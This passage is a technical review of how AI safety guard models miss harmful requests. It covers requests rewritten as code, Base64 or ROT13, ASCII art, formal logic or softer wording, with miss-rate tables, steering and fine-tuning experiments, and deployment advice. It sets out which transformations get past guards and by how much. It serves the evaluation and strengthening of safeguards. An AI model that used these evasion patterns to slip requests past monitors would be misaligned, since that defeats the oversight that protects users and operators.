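Guards also miss many harmful requests about programming, which is a different problem from missing requests written as code. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards, including the filters sold by Microsoft and AWS, on eight subject areas. The code generation area covers insecure programming patterns and biased programs, and the cybersecurity area covers threats such as malware and phishing. The table shows miss rates converted from the paper's recall figures.

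| Guard | Code generation missed | Cybersecurity missed |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 49.7% | 13.8% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 62.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 71.0% | 24.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 75.1% | 60.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 92.5% | 30.2% |
| OpenAI moderation, newer model | 99.9% | 53.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Safety | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| OpenAI moderation, older text model | 100% | 99.6% |

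No guard in the full test caught more than 56.1% of the harmful code generation requests. Their policies and training data may cover malware and hacking but not insecure or biased programs. That is a more likely main reason than trouble with technical language, because most of the guards in the table did far better on cybersecurity. Microsoft's very high miss rates in both areas are consistent with the narrow harm categories described earlier.

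Recall alone can also make a guard look better than it is. Kang and colleagues paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, so a guard that guessed at random would have recall and F1 of about 50%. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 has recall of 52.0% and F1 of 50.0% on code generation. Its recall is about seven times that of the 8-billion-parameter version, but it seems to be little better than guessing.

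ShieldGemma 2B's result may be misleading in a similar way. Its recall of 24.9% and F1 of 16.5% can't both come from a single balanced set, so they are probably averages over several categories. A guard would get about these figures if it flagged nearly every item, harmful or harmless, in one of four equal categories and nothing in the other three. If ShieldGemma 2B did this, it wasn't distinguishing harmful programming requests from harmless ones.

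These miss rates don't measure a drop in recall, because the benchmark doesn't pair its requests about code with the same requests in another format. Llama Guard 3 missed 92.5% of the harmful requests about code generation, but only 6% of the HarmBench requests that Zhang, Wang and colleagues had wrapped in code.

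## Which changes of form cost the most recall, and why

Small guard models lose nearly all their recall on encodings such as Base64. WildGuard, the only guard tested on both code and formal logic, loses about 70 points on them. Indirect wording in ordinary English lowers recall by between 17 and 79 points, depending on the guard. Those requests were plain sentences, so an unfamiliar format can't be the only reason guards miss reworded requests.

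### Three possible causes

As the bread examples showed, JSON records usually leave the words of a request visible, encodings hide them until someone decodes the text, and mathematical notation often replaces them. The code template in the previous section is harder to classify because it keeps every word, yet small models rarely managed to restate the request.

Each of these changes suggests a different reason for a miss, and each reason predicts a different test result.

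| Possible cause | What a test would find |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar format | The model underneath the guard can restate the request correctly, but the guard still passes it. Training on harmful and harmless examples in that format restores recall. |
| Inability to decode | The underlying model can't restate the request. Decoding the text before the guard sees it restores recall. |
| Loss of explicit wording | Recall falls in plain English too when the wording becomes indirect. Decoding doesn't help, but putting the blunt words back does. |

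The causes can combine. If someone encodes an indirect request, a decoder gives the guard an indirect English request, which it may still miss.

To separate the effects of format and wording, a tester could write four versions of each request, one blunt and one indirect in plain English, and the same two in code. The guard will do badly on both code versions if the format is responsible, and on both indirect versions if the wording is.

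### Text that the guard has to decode

*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) provides figures for two harm classifiers that the BELLS benchmarks didn't test on encodings. Out of 100 harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3 blocked none in Base64 and 2 in ROT13. WildGuard blocked none in either encoding. If a classifier blocks none of 100 prompts, its true block rate is probably below 4%.

The study mainly aimed to distinguish guards that can't read a prompt from guards that read it but fail to flag it. The researchers gave each guard's base model the encoded text and asked it to write out the original. They could use this measurement for only three of the encodings with Llama Guard 3 and four with WildGuard. They warn that the lack of a measurement for the others doesn't mean the model decoded nothing.

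Other evidence suggests that guard models most likely miss encoded requests because they cannot decode them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not decode Base64, and that none of the models it tested could decode ROT13. Llama Guard 3 is built on a model of the same family and size. Adding a decoder also raised Reflex-Guard's recall on Base64 from 7% to 100%, as expected if inability to decode was the cause.

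Teaching the model the cipher also seems to improve detection. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The researchers fine-tuned the underlying Llama 3.1 model on five ciphers and left the probes unchanged. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, rose to as much as 98.85%.

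Results like this can be inflated if the probe has already seen the test requests in plain text. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar transfer from plain text to the lookalike letters described earlier and got almost perfect separation, but AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81 on requests the probe had not seen in plain text. The probe had partly been recognising individual requests, so its first score was weak evidence that it could detect harm in new ones.

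Large general models can often decode Base64, and five of those in BELLS-O lost less than 4 points of recall on encodings. Most of them did poorly on ASCII art, where Waibl and colleagues report a median detection rate of 10.1% for general models.

### Visible words in a new frame

When the words stay readable, the usual error is a false alarm. In BELLS-O, dedicated detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, compared with 14.2% for general models. In a test by Mariaccia and colleagues, specialised tools made the opposite error. They recognised known jailbreak patterns but missed harmful content in unfamiliar formats. A guard that relies on familiar patterns would make both errors.

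The tests of AI agents also fit this account. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that shell commands raised false positives by 21 to 47 points on four of five specialised guards, without lowering recall.

The code template is an exception, because four of the five guards tested on it lost most of their recall even though the words were still there. The main cause is more likely the unfamiliar format than a failure to decode, although neither study shows that the guards themselves could read the template. The poor restatements suggest a failure to decode, but in the related test, two small models gave harmful answers to more than half of the code prompts when no guard was present. Even allowing for the disagreement between judges, these models could apparently follow the template well enough to act on it.

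### The same request in softer English

Karne's September 2026 study of safety monitors changed only the wording of 647 harmful requests (193 from Aegis 2.0, 168 from HarmBench and 286 from StrongREJECT). Each request had an indirect version that implied its aim, a direct version that stated it plainly, and a blunt version that stated it without any softening. One of the three was the original text, and a language model wrote the other two. Only 14 of the originals were indirect, which suggests that recall on such benchmarks barely measures how well a guard handles softer wording.

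Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chats and kept it fixed for all three versions. The table shows the share of the 647 requests that each guard flagged.

| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Loss from blunt to indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 15% | 77% | 94% | 79 points |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% | 59 points |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 45 points |
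| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 59% | 74% | 76% | 17 points |

Gpt-oss-safeguard is an OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. It lost the least recall, but it caught the fewest blunt requests. From 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

Flag rates rose steadily from indirect to direct to blunt requests. Length doesn't explain this, since the median requests were 46, 20 and 32 tokens long respectively. The difference between indirect and direct requests is more reliable than the one between direct and blunt requests. Two people checking a sample picked the indirect version as the least explicit 88% and 83% of the time, but put all three versions in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time.

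A guard would be right to pass an indirect request if softening had made it harmless. To check this, Karne sent every version to Gemma-4-31B-IT, the answering model, eight times. It answered 12 requests at least once in blunt form and 340 in indirect form. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version every time but answered a softer one. Two automated graders judged those answers against the original request, and for 297 of the 344 (86%) both found at least one harmful answer, so most of these requests could still get harmful help after softening.

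Llama Guard 3 let through 321 of these 344 requests in a version that the model answered. Qwen3Guard let through 245, WildGuard 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 153. Loosening the threshold to allow 10% false positives reduced WildGuard's misses to 39, but Llama Guard 3's only to 272. Under the same limit of 1% false positives, no pair of monitors in which either could flag a request beat the best single monitor.

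Guards and answering models seem to share this weakness. Karne also tested three monitors that read Gemma's internal activations, and they caught only 21% to 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found similar problems across 15 open models. On every model, one such monitor, Latent Guard, ranked reworded prompts by harm less accurately than a simple classifier based on words and word pairs. This is independent evidence that apparent readings of harm depend heavily on wording, though most of it concerns activation monitors rather than text guards.

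### Changing the guard's activations and leaving the text alone

Flag rates alone can't show why indirect requests get through, so Karne changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly while keeping the text the same. For half of the requests, he calculated the average difference between the guard's activations on the blunt and indirect versions. He then added some or all of that difference to the activations for indirect requests in the other half, using only requests that Gemma had answered.

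| Size of the shift | Towards blunt wording | Same, with the harm direction removed | Calculated from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| One fifth | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| Half | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| Full | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Half of the average difference raised the flag rate from 26% to 91%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the guard wasn't reacting to just any disturbance.

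The other two columns show tests of whether the shift worked by adding information about harm. Removing the direction in the guard's activations that best represented harm weakened the effect but left much of it. A shift calculated from blunt and indirect versions of 450 harmless requests worked almost as well as the original, so blunt phrasing itself evidently makes Qwen3Guard more likely to classify a request as harmful.

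This is strong evidence of a causal effect in one guard, though Karne describes the result only as consistent with his explanation, not as proof. Information about harm can be spread over several directions, so removing one may not remove all of it. Karne also applied the shift only to harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show how many harmless ones the guard would have flagged with the same shift.

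### Training the guard to ignore the wording

If a guard has learned to rely on blunt wording, different training data should reduce the problem. Karne fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 450 of the requests and tested it on others. The recall column below covers 105 indirect requests that Gemma answered and that were not in the training data. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to give 1% false positives on ordinary chats.

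| Training data | Recall on indirect requests | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 40.6% | 0.1% | 37.3% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 99.0% | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 90.5% | 1.3% | 29.6% |
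| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 90.2% | 0.8% | 13.3% |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings raised recall from 4.8% to 99.0%, but the guard then flagged 38.3% of indirect harmless requests. Only the harmful training examples had included indirect wording, and the guard had apparently learned to treat it as a sign of harm. When the harmless examples were also written in all three wordings, false positives fell to 1.3% and recall was still 90.5%.

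As the last column shows, even the best version still flagged 13.3% of the harmless requests from XSTest, about eight times the original rate. A developer of a medical or security product might reasonably reject that trade-off.

Training on harmful and harmless examples in all three wordings also raised Qwen3Guard's recall, from 23.8% to 88.9%. When Karne added 1,350 harmless requests from OR-Bench to the training data of a Qwen3Guard trained on the original wordings, recall on indirect requests fell from 42.2% to 3.5%. Most OR-Bench requests are indirect and touch on sensitive subjects, so the guard seems to have learned that this style is safe.

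Some of the improvement carried over to 24 sets of harmful requests that the training didn't use. Llama Guard 3's average recall on them rose from 30.2% to 44.0% after training with both kinds of examples in all three wordings. Those sets include misspellings, translations and persuasive appeals as well as ciphers, so the higher average doesn't show that the model improved on ciphers in particular.

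### What this implies for code and mathematics

Karne's reworded requests were all in plain English, so applying the results to code is an inference. If code appears in a guard's training data mainly in harmless programming questions, the guard may learn to treat code as safe. That would explain why WildGuard and three other guards missed most harmful requests in the code template. If code appears mainly in attacks, the guard may learn to treat it as harmful, which would fit the finding that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 61% of harmless requests in code. Researchers could test this by training a guard on harmful and harmless requests in both English and code.

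For mathematics, the loss of explicit wording is a more plausible cause, because rewriting a request as mathematics often removes its explicit terms. In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested models that answer requests and found that adding notation to the original words had far less effect than fully rewriting them, although the prompts also differed in length, complexity and formatting. Guards may behave the same way. WildGuard flagged 54% of Karne's indirect English requests and 30% of the formal logic prompts in the previous section, so indirectness could account for a good part of the loss on logic. However, the two studies used different requests, so we can't tell how much from this comparison.

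### Formats ranked by measured cost

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are the only guards with results for encodings, code and indirect wording. The table combines several studies that used different requests and thresholds, so small differences mean little.

| Form of the request | Flagged by WildGuard | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain or blunt English | 98% to 99% | 94% |
| Indirect English | 54% | 15% |
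| Formal logic | 30% | |
| Code template | 28% | 94% |
| ROT13 | 0% | 2% |
| Base64 | 0% | 0% |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 both do worst on encodings. But the code template lowered WildGuard's recall more than indirect wording did, while Llama Guard 3's recall fell 79 points on indirect wording and didn't fall on code. Any general ranking is therefore an average that may not hold for a particular guard.

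The ranking below is for specialised guards where such data exist, with results from BELLS-O filling some of the gaps.

| Place | Form | Measured loss of recall | How firm the place is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base64 and ROT13, without a decoder | 92 to 98 points for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, using plain-text recall from other studies | Firm for small guards |
| 2 | ASCII art | About 79 points between the median system's results with a suffix and in ASCII art | Fairly firm that the loss is large, but the data come from one run and mostly from general models |
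| 3, tied | Code template | 70 points for WildGuard, none for Llama Guard 3 | Firm for this template on WildGuard, weak for code in general |
| 3, tied | Formal logic | 68 points for WildGuard | Weak, with one guard and 100 requests |
| 5 | Indirect English | 17 to 79 points, with an average of 50 | The loss is well established on four guards, but its place below code is uncertain |
| 6 | Split words | From a 10-point loss to a 37-point gain for dedicated detectors | Weak, because most of these detectors also miss plain requests |
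| 7 | Attack templates in JSON, XML or Markdown, and tool calls as shell commands | None for the templates and at most 1.5 points for tool calls | Fairly firm, but both forms raise false alarms |

The ranking is different for general models. ASCII art lowers their recall the most, while Base64 and similar encodings lower it by anywhere from almost nothing to 63 points, depending on the model. Neither ranking includes ordinary JSON records, pseudo-code or set notation, because no published test gives a guard's recall drop on them.

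## How to use a measured miss rate when choosing and running a guard

To use a miss rate in a decision, a developer also needs to know how many requests the product receives, how many are harmful, and which formats they come in. A guard with good average recall may still miss most harmful requests wrapped in formats such as code or ciphers. When few requests are harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

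### One million requests

In this invented example, a product receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Of the harmful requests, 100 are wrapped in code or an encoding. The guard catches 90% of the plain harmful requests and 40% of the wrapped ones, and it flags 1% of harmless requests.

| Requests | Number | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 900 | 810 | 90 |
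| Harmful, wrapped | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,840 | 989,160 |

Overall recall is 850/1,000, or 85%. That is only 5 points below the 90% on plain requests, even though the guard misses most of the wrapped ones. If it missed all of them, overall recall would still be 81%. Wrapped requests make up 10% of the harmful traffic but 40% of the misses.

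The 85% also depends on the share of harmful requests that are wrapped, which attackers control. If half were wrapped, recall would fall to 65%, and if all were, to 40%. A second guard that catches 86% of plain requests and 80% of wrapped ones has almost the same average on the original mix, 85.4%, but its recall can't fall below 80% however the mix changes. If the main worry is deliberate evasion, a guard's lowest recall on any format the answering model can read is a better guide than its average.

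Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 850/10,840, or about 8%. It is low because there are 999 harmless requests for each harmful one. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 9%, while halving the false-positive rate to 0.5% would increase it to 15%.

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what the product does with flagged requests. If it blocks them, it rejects about 10,000 legitimate requests. If it sends them to a human reviewer, the reviewer reads about 13 requests to find one harmful one. If it sends them to a slower and more accurate model, that model checks only about 1% of the traffic.

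### Repeated attempts

A low miss rate per attempt gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a guard misses 4% of attempts and a user tries 20 different versions of a request. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.96²⁰ = 0.56.

At the 60% miss rate for wrapped requests in the example above, three attempts would be enough for a 94% chance.

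Sending the same prompt to a deterministic guard 20 times adds no information, because the verdict is the same each time. Some guards do give different verdicts on the same prompt, as gpt-oss-safeguard did in Karne's test.

The answering model can vary too, so a user whose prompt has passed the guard may get a refusal on the first try and an answer on a later one. Zhang, Guan and colleagues repeated sets of 100 wrapped requests on five commercial models with random sampling turned off, and between 0 and 28 verdicts per set on whether the answer was harmful changed. Some of this variation came from the judge, whose verdicts changed on 3 to 7 of one model's 100 answers even though the answers were identical both times.

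A guard's misses on different versions of the same request are rarely fully independent. If a guard missed every version of 4% of requests and no version of the others, the chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts would still be 4%. The true figure will usually be between 4% and 56%, so a tester should measure it by sending several versions of each request and counting the requests with at least one miss.

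Repeated attempts also make a user easier to detect. With a 4% miss rate, 20 attempts produce about 19 flags. Suspending an account after three flags would cut the chance of at least one miss from 56% to about 12%, as long as the user can't open another account. But false alarms also cluster. A programmer who pastes similar code all day might collect three flags in a morning, so a person should probably review the account before any suspension.

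### When the guard and the model fail on the same requests

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guards against jailbreaks, reports a guard's miss rate separately from the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer. Multiplying the miss rate by the model's compliance rate, the share of harmful requests the model answers without a guard, estimates that second share correctly only if the two failures are independent. If the model is more likely to answer the requests that get past the guard, the estimate is too low.

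Mixing formats can easily cause this error. The table applies results from Zhang, Guan and colleagues to an imagined mix of 90% plain requests and 10% requests written in their code template. In this part of their study, WildGuard blocked all 100 plain requests and 28 of 100 written in code.

| | InternVL3-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests answered without a guard | 5% | 45% |
| Code requests answered without a guard | 57% | 60% |
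| Plain requests answered with WildGuard | 0% | 0% |
| Code requests answered with WildGuard | 48% | 44% |
| Mix: miss rate × compliance rate | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| Mix: harmful answers calculated by format | 4.8% | 4.4% |

For InternVL3, WildGuard misses 7.2% of the mix, and the model answers 10.2% of it without a guard. The share that both gets past the guard and is answered is more than six times the 0.7% obtained by multiplying these rates, because the guard and the model are both weak on code. Multiplying causes a smaller error for Pixtral, which also answers many plain requests.

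Multiplying the guard's miss rate by the model's compliance rate works much better within a single format. For code, it gives 41% for InternVL3 and 43% for Pixtral, compared with measured rates of 48% and 44%. For formal logic, it gives 27% and 36%, compared with 25% and 31%. Guard misses and model compliance can still be correlated within one kind of request. In Karne's test of Llama Guard 3 with indirect wording, multiplying gives 45%, but about 50% of the requests got past both the guard and the model.

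A developer who has only separate figures for the guard and the model should multiply them for each format and weight the results by each format's share of traffic. Recording both the guard's and the model's outcome for each request is better, because the developer then doesn't have to assume the two are independent.

### False alarms on harmless code and mathematics

Products for programmers, students and scientists receive a lot of harmless code and notation, so a general false-positive rate may not apply to them. The clearest breakdown is in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a 2025 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 tested three unnamed cloud platforms with every filter at its strictest setting. The harmless prompts included code reviews, mathematics questions, general knowledge questions and image descriptions.

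| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input, of 123 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Code reviews among these | Mathematics among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 | 25 | 95 |

Unit 42 concludes that guards commonly misclassify code reviews. The first two platforms raised only seven false alarms, all on code reviews, so "commonly" fits only the third platform. The article doesn't give the number of prompts of each kind. If each of its four source datasets supplied 250 prompts, the three platforms flagged 0.4%, 2.4% and 10% of the code reviews, and the third also flagged 38% of the mathematics questions.

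The third platform blocked two more jailbreaks than the second, but also 125 more harmless prompts. In a million requests like these, the third would block about 131,000 harmless ones and the second about 6,000.

These results need some caution because Palo Alto Networks sells products for protecting AI systems and some counts don't add up. For the first platform, the article reports 123 jailbreaks, with 65 blocked and 51 missed, which leaves 7 unexplained.

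Newer tests on standard exercises have found fewer false alarms. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly low false-positive rates for several guards on HumanEval programming tasks and GSM8K mathematics problems. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports no false alarms on similar prompts for its own detector. However, HumanEval consists of short, tidy functions, and GSM8K consists of school problems in ordinary English. Neither resembles a long script pasted from a company's codebase or a page of symbols.

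Tools that look for dangerous patterns in code can have much higher false-alarm rates. *SkillGate* (2026) tested two scanners on 1,500 harmless skill files, which give coding agents instructions for particular tasks. One flagged 50.4% of the files and the other flagged 17.4%. These scanners aren't guard models, but a developer who adds one to a coding product will get the same complaints from users.

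A guard may have a low false-positive rate only because it flags very little, so a low rate doesn't prove that the guard is better. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other detectors flagged one and three. It attributes the lower numbers to more permissive rules, which also let more attacks through.

Wrong labels can also distort the miss rate. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its guard's false positives included prompts about covert poisoning and planned theft that the benchmark had labelled safe, and argues that the guard's actual false-positive rate is therefore lower than measured. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from an analysis of the guard's errors. Harmful prompts that the guard and the benchmark both labelled safe would not count as errors, so the analysis could overlook misses.

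### Choosing a remedy

Decoding the text before classifying it is the obvious first step for Base64, ROT13 and similar schemes. This takes little compute and removed Reflex-Guard's misses on Base64, but it can't help with indirect wording, and a similar step failed for code. The guard should also check the original text, since a decoding error could hide a request that the guard would otherwise have caught.

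Adding a general model as a second check can cover more formats, but the effect depends on how the product combines the two results. Flagging a request when either model flags it raises recall and adds false alarms, while requiring both models to flag it lowers recall and reduces false alarms.

In the million-request example, suppose 50,000 harmless requests contain code, structured data or encoded text. The product also sends these and the 100 wrapped harmful requests to a general model that catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 2% of the harmless ones. If either the guard or the general model can flag a request, the product catches at least 90 of the 100 wrapped requests instead of 40. It also raises at most 1,000 more false alarms, or 20 for each additional harmful request caught. Limiting the second check to unusual formats reduces the added delay and expense, because general models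 in BELLS-O were slower than specialised guards and the commercial ones were often much more expensive.

The other arrangement uses the general model to confirm flags. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms in the example and wrongly cleared 10% of the flagged harmful requests, precision would rise from 8% to 43%, but overall recall would fall from 85% to 76.5%. In *SkillGate*, a language-model check similarly cut one scanner's false alarms from 261 to 11. However, the combination identified only 27 malicious files, and the paper warns that a low false-positive rate is not enough on its own.

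A newer general model isn't necessarily a safer guard. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of models on jailbreak detection, each pair from the same family. The newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms in five pairs, but in three of those it also caught fewer attacks. For instance, GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts, down from 15.9% for GPT-5.2, but caught only 86.4% of the harmful ones, down from 90.5%. A developer should repeat the test before upgrading.

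Lowering the threshold is the easiest change, but it affects all traffic. Suppose it raises recall in the example to 93% on plain requests and 55% on wrapped ones, and the false-positive rate to 3%. The guard then catches 42 more harmful requests but raises 19,980 more false alarms, or about 476 for each additional catch. A lower threshold makes sense when many missed requests have scores just below the old one. It helps little when the guard scores encoded text as clearly harmless. For a guard that returns only a verdict, the nearest equivalent is a stricter mode.

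Screening the response is the best protection against wrappers that no one anticipated, because the guard can check what the model produced. In Unit 42's test of output filters, the model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks. The three platforms' filters stopped 9, 13 and 8 of the 14 it did not refuse, so they added protection beyond the model's own refusals. With so few cases, the differences between platforms are uncertain.

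Specialised guards can do well on explicit harmful answers. In Waibl and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard's strict mode caught 95.8% of them and flagged none of the harmless ones. But those answers were in ordinary prose, and a request written as code may produce an answer in code, which the output guard would have the same difficulty recognising as harmful. Output screening also happens too late to save the compute used to generate an answer, and it delays the reply unless the guard can check text as it arrives.

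For most products, it makes sense to add a decoder first, then screen responses, and then send requests in formats with poor measured recall to a general model. Lowering the threshold for everyone is a last resort unless the scores show that it would recover many misses. Teams that can train their own guard can also fine-tune it on harmful and harmless examples in the format where its recall is poor.

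### A checklist for reading a published figure

| Check | What the source should report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model or service release and the test date | Unit 42 finished testing before 10 March 2025 and doesn't name the platforms, so a buyer can't apply its rates to a current product. |
| Threshold | The threshold or mode, how the testers chose it, and the false-positive rate it produced | Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes have very different miss rates. |
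| Sample size | The number of harmful and harmless requests in each format | With no false alarms on 300 prompts, the true rate could still be about 1%, or roughly 10,000 false alarms per million requests. |
| Harmless controls | Results on harmless requests in the same format, similar to the product's traffic | Llama Guard 3's high recall on the code template came with many false alarms. |
| Intent check | The share of wrapped requests that kept their harmful meaning, and who checked them | Otherwise a correct verdict on a request that is no longer harmful may count as a miss. |
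| Unit counted | Whether the figure counts attempts or requests, and guard misses or harmful answers | A low miss rate per attempt can hide a high chance of a miss over many attempts. |
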